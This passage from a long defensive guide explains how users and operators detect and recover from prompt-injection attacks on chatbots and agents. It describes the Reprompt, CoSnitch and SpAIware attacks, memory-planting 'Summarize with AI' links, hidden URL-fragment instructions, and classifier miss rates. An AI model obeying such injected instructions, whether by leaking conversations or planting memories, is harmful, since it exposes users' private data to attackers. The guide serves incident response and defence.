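A company can prevent much of this by restricting what its chatbot can do. At Dartmouth College, the chatbot's email tool can write only to the person who is signed in, and it adds a footer naming the chatbot and the user, according to Dartmouth's *Email Tool*. An injection might still make it send that user a misleading email. Heaton advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to add a second check, preferably by a person, before the chatbot moves money or data or gives anyone access. The demonstrations suggest that this person should check the original account or order, because the chatbot's summary may be wrong.

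### Where signs may appear outside the chat

Even when the conversation looks normal, a user may find evidence of a compromise in the accounts that the chatbot or a thief could reach, though each account's records have different gaps.

| Where to look | What might appear | Why nothing might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Account notices | A password reset she didn't request, a new device, a changed email address | The attacker may have redirected later notices to himself |
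| Login records | An unknown device, or a login at an unfamiliar time or place | The attacker may seem to be nearby, or may use a stolen access token without signing in |
| Sent messages and posts | Something she didn't write, or replies to it | The attacker may delete it, and mail from a company's system won't be in her sent folder |
| Card and bank statements | A payment she doesn't recognise, sometimes a small one | The thief may not have used the card yet |

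One unrequested reset notice is weak evidence of an attack, since another person may have mistyped a username. It is more worrying if the password then stops working or the app logs the user out, as happened to Wong. The notice may be fake, like Permiso's, so the user should check the account directly for recent changes instead of following the notice's link.

The location in a login record can be misleading. A genuine login through a mobile network may appear to come from another city, and the Instagram attackers reportedly used services that made them seem to be in the account owner's region. An unfamiliar device is usually a better clue than an unfamiliar place, and a record of recent changes to the email address or phone number is better still.

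If the chatbot can send email, the user should check her sent and deleted folders and any rules that forward or hide messages. A friend's reply to a message she never wrote may be the first clue. For payment cards, an instant alert from the bank is more useful than a monthly statement because it gives her a chance to report the first fraudulent payment before more follow.

None of these places would have revealed the leak in the ChatGPT experiment. Nobody signed in to an account, sent an email or spent any money. The attacker's server had a record of the stolen birthday, and the provider may have had a record of the addresses its browsing tool opened, but a user can't normally inspect either.

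### Whether it is still worth watching the conversation

Watching for odd behaviour takes little effort and can catch crude attacks, such as an injection that produces nonsense or an out-of-place security notice like Permiso's.

False alarms do little harm if the user just ignores an odd link and finds the site herself, but they do more if she abandons a useful service or reports a compromise every time something looks odd.

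False reassurance may be a bigger problem. A month of normal answers is little evidence of whether a hidden instruction in an email could make a chatbot leak a user's messages. But someone who has learned a list of red flags might take those answers as proof that the chatbot is safe and connect it to her mailbox. Before connecting it, she should consider what an attacker could take or do without her noticing, and whether the convenience is worth that risk.

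Known cases may also make attacks seem more visible than they are. Users can report a strange link or a rude reply, but silent leaks are usually found only by the operator or by researchers who test for them. Even Meta, which could examine its own systems, took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers.

Some protections work even when nobody notices an attack. If Meta's description is correct, two-factor authentication would have kept the attackers out of every Instagram account they entered.

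## How operators detect a compromise in logs and alerts

An operator can compare thousands of conversations, while a user sees only one. The operator can also see what went into each answer, including the system prompt, retrieved passages, saved memories and tool calls. Both are possible only if the chatbot's software has recorded the conversations and these details.

Suppose a customer complains that a shop's chatbot sent her to a fake delivery page. The operator opens the record of her session and finds that the link came from a customer review, which the retrieval module had copied into the chatbot's context. The same review was in the context of 40 other sessions, and the chatbot gave out the link in 25 of them. The operator now knows which review to test and which customers to warn.

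### What to record

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, session number and user | Who received the odd answer, and when the trouble started |
| The user's messages and the answer as displayed | Whether the user or the chatbot introduced a link |
| Versions of the system prompt, model and settings | Whether the operator or provider changed something just before |
| The exact text of each retrieved passage, its source and the date of collection | Which page, file or review contained an instruction |
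| Memory entries read and written | Which session planted a false entry |
| Tool calls, including the details passed to each tool, the results and the credentials used | What the chatbot did and where it sent data |
| Filter scores, blocked actions and human approvals | Why a safeguard did or didn't stop the attack |

Each record in Microsoft's audit log for Copilot gives the user, the time and the application, and lists the files, emails and sites that Copilot read. One flag shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in a particular file or email, and another marks a suspected jailbreak in a message. The record can also include the plugins and the versions of the agent and model.

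However, the log records only each message's number, not its text. An investigator could learn that Copilot read a suspicious document but not whether the answer repeated a link from it. Companies can get the text of prompts through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and compliance investigations, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, warns that monitoring prompts and responses can be expensive.

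A missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a gap in the audit log's details about SharePoint files that Copilot had used. Microsoft fixed the gap in August 2025. Microsoft also notes in its instructions for investigators that another table of Copilot activity stays empty unless an organization has already deployed the service that fills it.

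Logs also expire. Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers, so a 30-day log would have been missing the first two weeks of the attack.

### The privacy cost

A complete log holds everything customers typed, including any health details and passwords they shouldn't have entered. If the chatbot can read a mailbox, the log may also hold messages from people who have never used the chatbot. A thief who gets into the log can take all of this without manipulating the model.

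Operators can reduce the risk by removing passwords and card numbers before saving a conversation, storing names separately and limiting which employees can read the text. For public text such as reviews, they need to save only one copy of each version and refer to it in each session's record.

Deciding how long to keep private text is harder. Deleting it after a week protects customers, but a planted memory may not affect an answer until much later. Operators could delete the text early and keep the metadata, such as times, file names and tool names. An investigator could then still find the sessions that used a poisoned file, but not what the chatbot wrote in them. Operators could instead keep full text only for sessions that set off an alert, but they would then lose the text of the session in which a planted instruction arrived if that session set off no alert.

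### Where a phishing link came from

Microsoft Defender for Cloud is a security service that can monitor AI applications built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It raises an alert when a link to a known phishing site appears in a conversation. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* separates these alerts by where the link came from, because each source requires a different investigation.

| Origin of the link | Possible causes | Where to look first |
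|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Someone is trying to corrupt the chatbot or reach other people through its tools, or a customer is asking whether a link is safe | The user's account and session, and anything the chatbot saved or sent |
| The chatbot's answer | A poisoned knowledge base, an altered system prompt, a tampered model, or an invented address that a criminal has registered | The retrieved passages, recent changes, and other sessions with the same link |
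| A tool's output | A hostile web page, a compromised tool, or a phishing email that was already in the mailbox | The tool, and the page or message it returned |
| Unknown | Any of the above | The link's earliest appearance in the session's log |

Microsoft rates all four as high severity. Its name for the alert about the chatbot's answer refers to a "corrupted" application, model or data source as the cause. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community site, lists poisoned training data, altered system instructions and unauthorised access among the possible causes. But a model that nobody has tampered with could also set off this alert by inventing an address like those in Unit 42's study.

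Microsoft released its alerts for agents as a public preview on 2 February 2026. Only these alerts have a separate class for links in a tool's output. For other applications, an investigator has to work out from the log whether a bad link in an answer came from a tool.

A Defender alert can include the user's prompt and the model's response, with any passwords or keys blacked out. *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025), another post on the community site, describes a fictional outdoor shop whose chatbot reveals a credential. The analyst first sees from the application's name that this chatbot should not be handling credentials. The analyst then uses the user's identity and IP address to find out who received the credential, and the name of the data store to find out where it came from.

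Shiran_H says this evidence is rarely stored anywhere else. A company that relies on Defender alone may therefore have the full text of suspicious sessions but nothing to compare them with.

### Unusual tool calls and unusual data

Defender also raises an alert when an application tries to use a tool in an unexpected way. Microsoft rates this alert as low severity, so a busy team may leave it until last. That could be a mistake, because an unexpected tool call may be the only trace of a data leak. In the ChatGPT experiment, the stolen birthday was sent out in a single web request.

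The alert covers applications connected to an Azure OpenAI model. Unusual behaviour triggers it, so it may miss a harmful action that looks routine. If a support chatbot sends hundreds of emails a day, one more to an attacker's address may not stand out.

Another alert, still in preview, looks for types of sensitive information that haven't appeared in an application's responses before. If a shop's chatbot starts giving out passport numbers, this alert might reveal it. It is less suited to a bank's chatbot that routinely discusses account numbers, because a stolen account number is the same type of information as the ones it normally gives out.

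Microsoft says this alert won't work at first on new resources or newly added subscriptions, because it has to learn what is normal. Microsoft doesn't say how long that takes. If an attack is under way during that period, the system might learn to treat the leak as normal.

Alerts also take time to appear. Microsoft warns that some take longer than others, and its documentation for managed agents describes their alerts as "near-real-time". The birthday leak took five seconds, so even a fast alert might help only with the investigation.

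### Microsoft's playbook for prompt abuse

In March 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating what it calls prompt abuse. The term covers users' attempts to override a chatbot's rules or extract confidential data, as well as instructions hidden in outside text.

In the playbook's worked example, a finance analyst receives a link to a news article by email and summarises it with an AI tool that her company hasn't approved. After a # sign, the link contains a hidden instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, but the tool copies the whole link into the model's context, so the analyst gets a slanted summary of a genuine article.

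An investigator who opened the article would find nothing wrong, and the website's records wouldn't contain the instruction. To find the instruction, she would need the full link from the email or the exact text the tool gave the model. The company doesn't run the tool, so it may have only the email.

The playbook has five steps:

1. Find out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files are involved.
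2. Monitor prompts and the tools' behaviour, and use tools that strip hidden parts from links.
3. Restrict which tools and devices can reach company data.
4. Investigate odd output by matching the AI activity with the links people opened and the files the tools read, and block access if necessary.
5. Keep the list of approved tools up to date, extend the monitoring and train employees to question AI output.

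This is a sensible order of work, but Microsoft uses its own products for each step and overstates what they can do. It claims that after the second step, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries or reveal sensitive context". It gives no test results to support this, and independent tests of injection detectors make the claim hard to believe.

In a guide that Microsoft published in June 2026, the investigator first finds out who used the AI system, when, and which service they used. She then checks what the system read and whether that was normal for the task. She considers alerts about injections or exposed credentials only after these steps. An alert about a document is easier to judge once she knows whether the chatbot opened it and what it did next.

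### Searching for links that plant memories

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described in February 2026 leave evidence in a company's traffic because the link contains the instruction to the assistant. Microsoft published three searches for such links in emails, Teams chat messages and records of what employees clicked.

Each search selects links to well-known assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, decodes the prewritten request in the address, and checks it for words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" and "cite". The searches cover a week by default, and an investigator can extend them to 30 days. The search of clicks works only for companies that use Safe Links, a Microsoft feature that checks links when people open them.

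A match in an email shows only that someone sent the link, while a match in the click records shows that an employee opened it. Neither shows that the assistant saved anything, so someone has to check the employee's saved memories. If the click happened more than 30 days ago, the record of it may be gone even though the memory remains.

The word list will also produce false alarms. A harmless link that asks an assistant to summarise an article and cite its sources would match "cite". The search can also miss instructions that are worded differently or written in another language. The email and Teams searches can't find buttons that employees clicked while browsing, so Microsoft suggests searching browser histories and the logs of web proxies, the servers that relay a company's web traffic, in the same way. This could expose employees' private questions, because a link to an assistant may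 contain one.

### Four ways to detect an attack

A list of known phishing sites is the simplest tool. A match is strong evidence that a link is dangerous, although it doesn't show how the link got there. The list won't catch a phishing site too new to be on it, or a poisoned memory that makes the chatbot recommend a legitimate company.

An operator can also plant a marker in the system prompt, such as a random string of 20 letters, and have software search for it in answers and outgoing requests. The string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so a match almost certainly means part of the system prompt has leaked. A match doesn't show whether an attacker or a curious user was responsible. The marker won't appear if the model paraphrases its instructions, or if an attack doesn't involve the system prompt. A similar marker in a fake customer record can reveal that someone is extracting data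 from a database, since no genuine customer would need that record.

Classifiers are models trained to score text by how much it resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or raises an alert. In June 2026 Microsoft recommended its own classifier, Prompt Shields, for checking what tools return before an agent reads it. Unlike a list of links, a classifier can detect an attack nobody has recorded before, but it can also flag harmless text.

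The remaining method checks whether the chatbot's next action fits what the user asked for, regardless of how the text looks. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that does this in two stages. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the expected tool calls and where the details of each should come from. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a $50 bill, the amount has to be $50. An action that matches the plan goes ahead.

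Any other action goes to a second check, because a legitimate task can change as the agent learns more. A model rates how necessary the action is for the user's task. The system combines this rating with scores for relevance, the reliability of the source and the harm a mistake could do, then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user. It saves the scores as a record of the decision for investigators.

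In a test of 320 attacks on an agent, SIEVE cut their success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%. The agent still completed 97.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. A stricter system from other researchers let through 2.81% of the attacks, but its agent completed only 42.5% of the ordinary tasks.

Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that got past SIEVE. In each, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, email or calendar event, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to carry out the action item from a meeting, and the attacker had changed the action item in the calendar entry to sharing a budget file with an outsider. Sharing the file fit the user's request, so the check could not identify it as an attack. To detect it, an operator would need a trusted copy of the original entry or other independent evidence.

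### How often classifiers are wrong

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a retailer and an airline), and saved the results to get text that was certain to be harmless. Liu then added published attacks and ran the calls again. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

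At their normal settings, the classifiers flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of the harmless tool results. One of them, PIGuard, gave its highest attack score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

Liu also adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of the harmless text in each set, then measured how many attacks it caught. The table shows results for six of them.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped, normal settings | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
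|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

An operator who chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. These examples didn't contain the attacks in Liu's main test, but they closely resembled them. Horizon-Labs had trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, so the text in AgentDojo and τ-bench was similar in form to its training data, even though the attacks were new.

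The τ-bench results are the most relevant to a shop because Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. But both sets of tasks are simulations, and real web pages are messier, so an operator should measure false alarms on its own chatbot's tool results, as Liu recommends.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem with classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Given one attack and one harmless text from collections it had trained on, the main classifier scored the attack higher 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% for collections it had never seen. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but the result doesn't favour any product.

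A harmless message can trigger a false alarm if it contains a word common in attacks, such as "ignore" in "ignore my last message, I gave you the wrong order number." *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers on harmless prompts containing suspicious words. One classifier, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own classifier and one other flagged none.

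*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that the attacks classifiers miss are less likely to work. The attacks that two production classifiers missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, roughly 40% of the time in both cases. The classifiers missed 53–68% of all the attacks that succeeded.

Published detectors have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits.

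### A thousand alerts for nine attacks

When attacks are rare, most alerts are false alarms, even if the detector is good. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 sessions a day and an attacker has injected 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of injected sessions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
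|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 9 | 9 |
| All alerts per day | About 1,009 | About 109 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Average time between alerts | 86 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Staff time at five minutes per alert | 84 hours | 9 hours |

For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one ordinary session in 11,000. Overall accuracy hides this problem because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of sessions correctly but catch no attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for judging detectors at low false-alarm rates, because one with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts.

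False alarms become more common if the detector checks each tool result separately. If a session has five results and the detector wrongly flags 1% of results at random, about 4.9% of ordinary sessions, or roughly 4,900 a day, will set off an alert.

At any of these rates, an operator who shut down the whole chatbot after every alert would rarely have it running. Anyone could also take it offline by typing something suspicious. Ending only the affected session is less drastic, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would still cut off about 1,000 innocent customers a day to stop nine attacks.

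Automatic responses make more sense when a mistake would do little harm. The software could remove a suspicious link from an answer, leave out a flagged passage, or hold a refund until an employee approves it. Automatically shutting down the chatbot requires much stronger evidence, such as the same known phishing link appearing in answers to many customers.

Human review is also impractical at 1,009 alerts a day because it would take more than ten full-time reviewers. They would dismiss about 111 false alarms for every real attack and might well start dismissing alerts without reading them. One person could nearly keep up with 109 alerts a day.

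Grouping alerts by the text that caused them can save much of this work. If all nine true alerts came from one customer review, an employee would have to read the review only once. Grouping would also help with many false alarms. If a chatbot confirms 300 password changes a day, a classifier like PIGuard could produce 300 identical alerts, and an employee could recognise them all as harmless at once. The number of alerts a text causes is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is malicious.

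Grouping alerts helps less with an attack on a single person, which may produce only one alert. Reviewers should therefore start with sessions in which the chatbot sent an email, moved money or passed private data to another service, even if the alert is rated low severity.

One of the ten injected sessions sets off no alert at either false-alarm rate. The operator may learn of it only if the customer notices something and reports it.

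## Ending the session, and what survives it

A customer who suspects a compromise will probably close the chat before she reports it. The chatbot may still be working on the provider's servers, though, and anything it has saved stays in her account. Starting a new chat, deleting the old one and signing out each have different effects.

The table shows what these actions do in ChatGPT. It is based on OpenAI's help pages *Memory in ChatGPT*, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*.

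| Action | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a running task | The work in progress | Anything already sent or changed, and the injected text in the conversation |
| Close the tab | The view on that device | Background tasks, the login and the saved chat |
| Start a new chat | Direct use of the old conversation's text | Memories, custom instructions, connected apps and scheduled tasks |
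| Delete the chat | The conversation, which nobody can restore | Saved memories, files saved separately, and any scheduled task, which pauses |
| Delete a saved memory | Later use of that entry | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turn memory off | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if she turns it back on |
| Delete a scheduled task | Its future runs | The chat in which she created it |
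| Disconnect an app | Future access to that app | Chats that already contain its data |
| Sign out | The login on that device | Logins elsewhere, memories and connected apps |
| Sign out on all devices | All ChatGPT logins, within about 30 minutes | Memories, connected apps and logins in Codex's command-line tool |

Closing the tab does the least to end a session. ChatGPT can keep working on websites after the user leaves the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The task pauses if ChatGPT needs information or a confirmation, and it stops if a site requires the user to sign in. Codex Cloud, a service for programming tasks, runs on OpenAI's computers and can continue while the user's computer is asleep, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

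Leaving the tab interrupts some tasks. In November 2025 OpenAI described a Watch Mode that paused ChatGPT's agent if the user moved away from a sensitive site, such as her bank's. Since she may not know whether leaving will interrupt her task, she should use the stop button and check that the work has ended.

OpenAI's safety advice still suggests using logged-out mode in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which may no longer work. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app or a Chrome extension. Conversations held in Atlas stay in the user's ChatGPT account, so one containing injected instructions could remain there even after Atlas shuts down.

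OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* says that logging out of all sessions disconnects unauthorised devices immediately, but its page on active sessions says this can take up to 30 minutes. Assuming the longer time is safer, because an intruder could read old chats before being disconnected. People whose accounts are linked to their employer's sign-in system don't have the active sessions page and may need the employer's help.

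Other chatbots divide these controls differently. Claude's equivalent signs the user out of browsers, phones and desktop apps immediately, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions*. To sign out of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user has to remove its token on a separate settings page. Copilot and Gemini users should check those products' own settings before relying on any row of the table.

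### Reprompt: an attack that continued after the tab closed

*Reprompt*, published by the security company Varonis in January 2026, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed one click on a link. The link led to Microsoft's real Copilot site and carried a prewritten request in its address, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons do. Copilot ran the request immediately under the victim's login. The victim didn't have to type anything, install a plugin or connect another service.

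The request made Copilot contact a server that the researchers controlled. The server sent back another instruction, Copilot sent the answer in its next message, and the exchange continued this way. In the demonstration, the server requested the user's local time, then her location, what Copilot had learned about her, and a summary of her last conversation. A real attacker could have based each question on the previous answer.

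Closing the tab didn't stop the theft, because the victim's login remained valid and the exchange could continue without her. Someone who later examined the link could see how the attack began but not what data it stole, since the later instructions came from the server. Varonis says security software on the victim's computer would have missed those instructions for the same reason.

Copilot could only reveal what it could read, so Varonis goes too far in claiming there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take. The company doesn't report how long the exchange could continue after the tab closed, or whether signing out would have ended it. Volvoikar's advice to sign out and back in after such an incident is sensible, because the attack relied on an active login, but it is untested.

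Reprompt affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that Microsoft patched it that month. Volvoikar found no evidence that criminals had used it, but this is only moderately reassuring because victims would have seen few signs of the attack.

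In June 2026 Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack that did work on the business version of Copilot, through its search function. Two months later it published CoSnitch, another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. This one could also read a connected mailbox, files and calendar. Again, the injected request ran to completion even if the victim closed the tab. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) states that the company told Microsoft about the flaws in December 2025, that Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026, and that there was no sign of criminal use.

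### Why a new chat can inherit an old attack

A new chat doesn't include the web page that carried the injection, but any memory entry the injection created can still influence the chatbot's first answer.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a single injection could affect every ChatGPT conversation that followed. He planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made its Mac app send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI then blocked that way of sending data out of the app. Rehberger called the method SpAIware and later applied the idea to Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft has patched the flaws he reported, according to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

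CoSnitch also included a memory attack. Varonis had Copilot summarise a prepared web page, which planted an instruction in Copilot's memory of the user while the summary looked normal. The instruction survived signing out, changing the password, revoking login sessions and enrolling the device again, because those steps control access to the account and don't remove what is stored in it. Varonis calls the instruction permanent, although the user could delete it in Copilot's memory settings. United Nations University recommends checking those settings every month. Microsoft's patch should stop new entries of this kind, but Varonis doesn't say whether the patch removed existing ones.

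A chatbot's memory can also change long after it reads the hostile text. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers them, and the assistant saves an entry that sends the user's schedule to the attacker. A user who checked only the conversation in which the memory changed would miss the document.

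Microsoft 365 Copilot now checks text for injections before saving it to memory, and compares explicit requests to save a memory with what the user asked for. Microsoft doesn't say how many attacks these checks stop. Copilot also records memory updates in the organisation's audit log, so an employee can ask the security staff when an entry changed. Varonis found no such log entry when it attacked the consumer version, and the only record was in the memory settings.

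ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect since 2024. The older version keeps a list of saved entries. The newer one maintains a summary and can draw on past chats, custom instructions, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out, so a clean summary doesn't prove that nobody has planted anything in memory. Answers may come with a list of sources, but that may be incomplete too. Where the option exists, the user can switch back to the older version to see individual entries.

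In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the summary shows but doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may learn the planted claim again from the old chat if the user later turns memory back on. To remove the claim fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first appeared, and any file or email that repeats it. If the text is in a connected mailbox, the user can delete the email or disconnect the mailbox.

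Temporary Chats never create or update memories, but they can now use existing ones. If a user follows the earlier advice to compare answers in a Temporary Chat, she has to select "Unpersonalized" before it begins for the comparison to be fair, because she can't change the setting afterwards.

### Scheduled tasks, saved instructions and files

A scheduled task is a request that ChatGPT carries out later or repeatedly, such as checking email every morning. Deleting or archiving the chat where the user created the task only pauses it, and someone with access to the account can resume it. OpenAI doesn't list signing out among the actions that pause a task. To remove the task, the user has to delete it on the Scheduled page.

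Some tasks start when something happens in another service, such as a new message in Gmail or Slack. Together, a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. Even a task she created herself could become a problem if it reads every new email, because an attacker's next message would reach the chatbot without her opening a chat. OpenAI may pause a task for her approval before it sends a message or changes data elsewhere. She should read these requests carefully, because approving one could let a hostile action go ahead.

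ChatGPT creates tasks from ordinary requests, so an injected request might be able to create one. OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe such an attack, and ChatGPT displays a confirmation when it creates a task. An unfamiliar task can also be harmless. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a task called "Weekly finances update" that the user never asked for.

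Custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond in every chat, are separate from memory. An intruder could edit them, so the user should read them even if the list of memories shows nothing suspicious. The user should also check files. A document in ChatGPT's Library, or in Space on some accounts, remains there after the user deletes the chat that used it, and memory may draw on Library files. Files added to a project or a custom version of ChatGPT stay there until someone removes them.

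Deleting a shared conversation removes its link, but a colleague who has already continued it keeps a private copy, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. If the original contained injected text, the copy may contain it too. A shared task's link stays available after the creator deletes the chat, so the user needs to delete the link separately and warn anyone who has scheduled a copy.

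### What to do, in order

1. Stop the running task. An agent can send an email or change a file while the user is still deciding whether something is wrong. Stopping it doesn't undo what it has done.
2. Don't click, answer or approve anything. A link may lead to a phishing site, an answer may give an attacker more information, and an approval may restart a task that has paused.
3. Save the conversation. She should copy the text, take screenshots that show the time, and note which pages, files or emails the chatbot had read. This comes before closing the chat because a Temporary Chat won't appear in her history, and a shop's chat window may not keep a transcript she can reach.
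4. Close the session. The injected text may still be in its context, so every further message gives it another chance to work.
5. Check what the chatbot has saved and done. This means memories, custom instructions and scheduled tasks, then sent messages and recent changes in the connected accounts. ChatGPT's Scheduled page includes each task's run history, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*. She should take a screenshot of anything suspicious before deleting it.
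6. Disconnect any connector the chatbot could have misused. This prevents further access through that link while she or the operator investigates. She should write down which services were connected, because an investigator will need the list.
7. Report it to the operator. On a shop's website that is the shop, which can check whether other customers received the same answer. For ChatGPT it is OpenAI, whose staff may review a reported website and apply filters so that the chatbot relies on it less, according to OpenAI.

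If messages are still going out after the user presses stop, disconnecting the mailbox comes before taking screenshots, because another stolen document would do more harm than a missing screenshot. If the user has seen only one odd product link, and the chatbot has no memory, tools or connectors, closing the chat is enough, though the user can also report it.

Kaspersky tells users to undo any changes and immediately change their passwords if something looks wrong. After one strange answer, a user needs to change only the passwords she typed into the chat and those the chatbot could read elsewhere. In its CoSnitch tests, Varonis got Copilot to retrieve an email that contained a password in plain text, so a user who had connected her mailbox should search it for passwords and reset links.

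### Whether to delete the chat

Volvoikar recommends deleting a suspicious chat along with any others the user doesn't recognise. This removes text that might influence later answers, and it protects private details. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* adds that deleting a chat removes data the chat had retained from connected apps, such as the contents of an email.

Deleting the chat may also destroy the best evidence. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, and its support staff can't restore one for the user even during that time. An operator that receives only "your chatbot sent me a strange link" will have trouble finding the session, especially if its own log has expired. The exact wording and time make the search much easier. A bank may also want to see what persuaded a customer to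 pay.

Archiving a chat removes it from the main list but keeps the text, and memory can still draw on it. A user who archives an injected conversation and leaves memory on may therefore preserve the attack along with the evidence. She can instead turn off memory, keep the chat until the operator or bank has what it needs, and then delete it before turning memory back on.

Screenshots don't show where a link leads or any hidden text on a page the chatbot read. The user can record the link addresses by copying them without opening the links. A data export can't replace a screenshot of a suspicious scheduled task, because exports from personal ChatGPT accounts leave those tasks out.

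Screenshots with card numbers and passwords covered are a safer way to share the conversation than a public link. Anyone with the link can read the chat, and a recipient who continues it brings the injected text into a new session. Employees using a company account should ask the security team before deleting the chat, because the team may have to preserve it.

### After a click, a payment or a disclosed password

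If the user only opened a link, she should close the page without entering anything. The attacker may have learned her internet address and whatever information the link contained, but opening a page doesn't by itself reveal her saved passwords. If the page downloaded a file or told her to run a command, the risk is greater, and she should disconnect that computer from the internet and have it scanned for malware. She should also change important passwords from a different device, because malware on the first one could record the new passwords.

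A user who typed a password into the chat should change it at once on the real site, not through a link in the chat, and anywhere else she has used it. She should then sign out on all devices. If she signed out before changing the password, a thief could sign back in with the old one. She should also turn on two-factor authentication and check that the recovery email address and phone number are still hers. For an email account, she should check for new forwarding rules, which could keep sending her messages to a thief after the password change. Developers who use OpenAI's services through an API key, which works like a password for software, should also replace the key if someone may have seen it.

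If she has paid by card or typed in the card number, she should call the issuer on the number printed on the card, without waiting for a fraudulent charge to appear. The issuer can block the card, send a new one and tell her how to dispute the payment. If she paid by bank transfer, she should call the bank immediately and ask it to stop or recall the money, which becomes harder once the recipient has moved it. If she paid with a gift card, the company that issued it may be able to freeze any remaining balance, and she will need the card and the receipt.

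If she shared a one-time code, she should contact the bank or service that sent it just as quickly, because the payment or password change it approved may still be reversible.

Identity documents and national identity numbers are harder to replace than passwords. In countries with credit reference agencies, she can ask them to restrict access to her file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in her name. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission takes reports of fraud and provides recovery plans for identity theft. Elsewhere, the police or the national fraud-reporting service can take a report, and a bank or insurer may ask for the report's reference number.

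She should be suspicious of anyone who then contacts her and offers to recover the money for a fee. Fraudsters often approach people who have already lost money, and a conversation with a compromised chatbot could give them enough detail to sound like her bank.

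## Revoking tokens and other access

Disconnecting a chatbot from a user's mailbox may not end its access at once, because a thief may have copied the credentials, and some services keep accepting cancelled credentials for a while.

### How a chatbot gets into an account

When a user connects an assistant to her email, her browser takes her to the email provider's sign-in page, where she signs in and approves a list of permissions, such as reading messages. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token, and the operator stores both. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard numbered RFC 6749, sets out this procedure, and many connectors follow it.

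The access token is a temporary pass that the assistant presents each time it reads a message. The email service usually accepts the token from anyone who has it. When the token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the issuer, the part of the email provider that hands out tokens, and gets a new access token. The user doesn't have to sign in again, so a connection she approved once can last for months.

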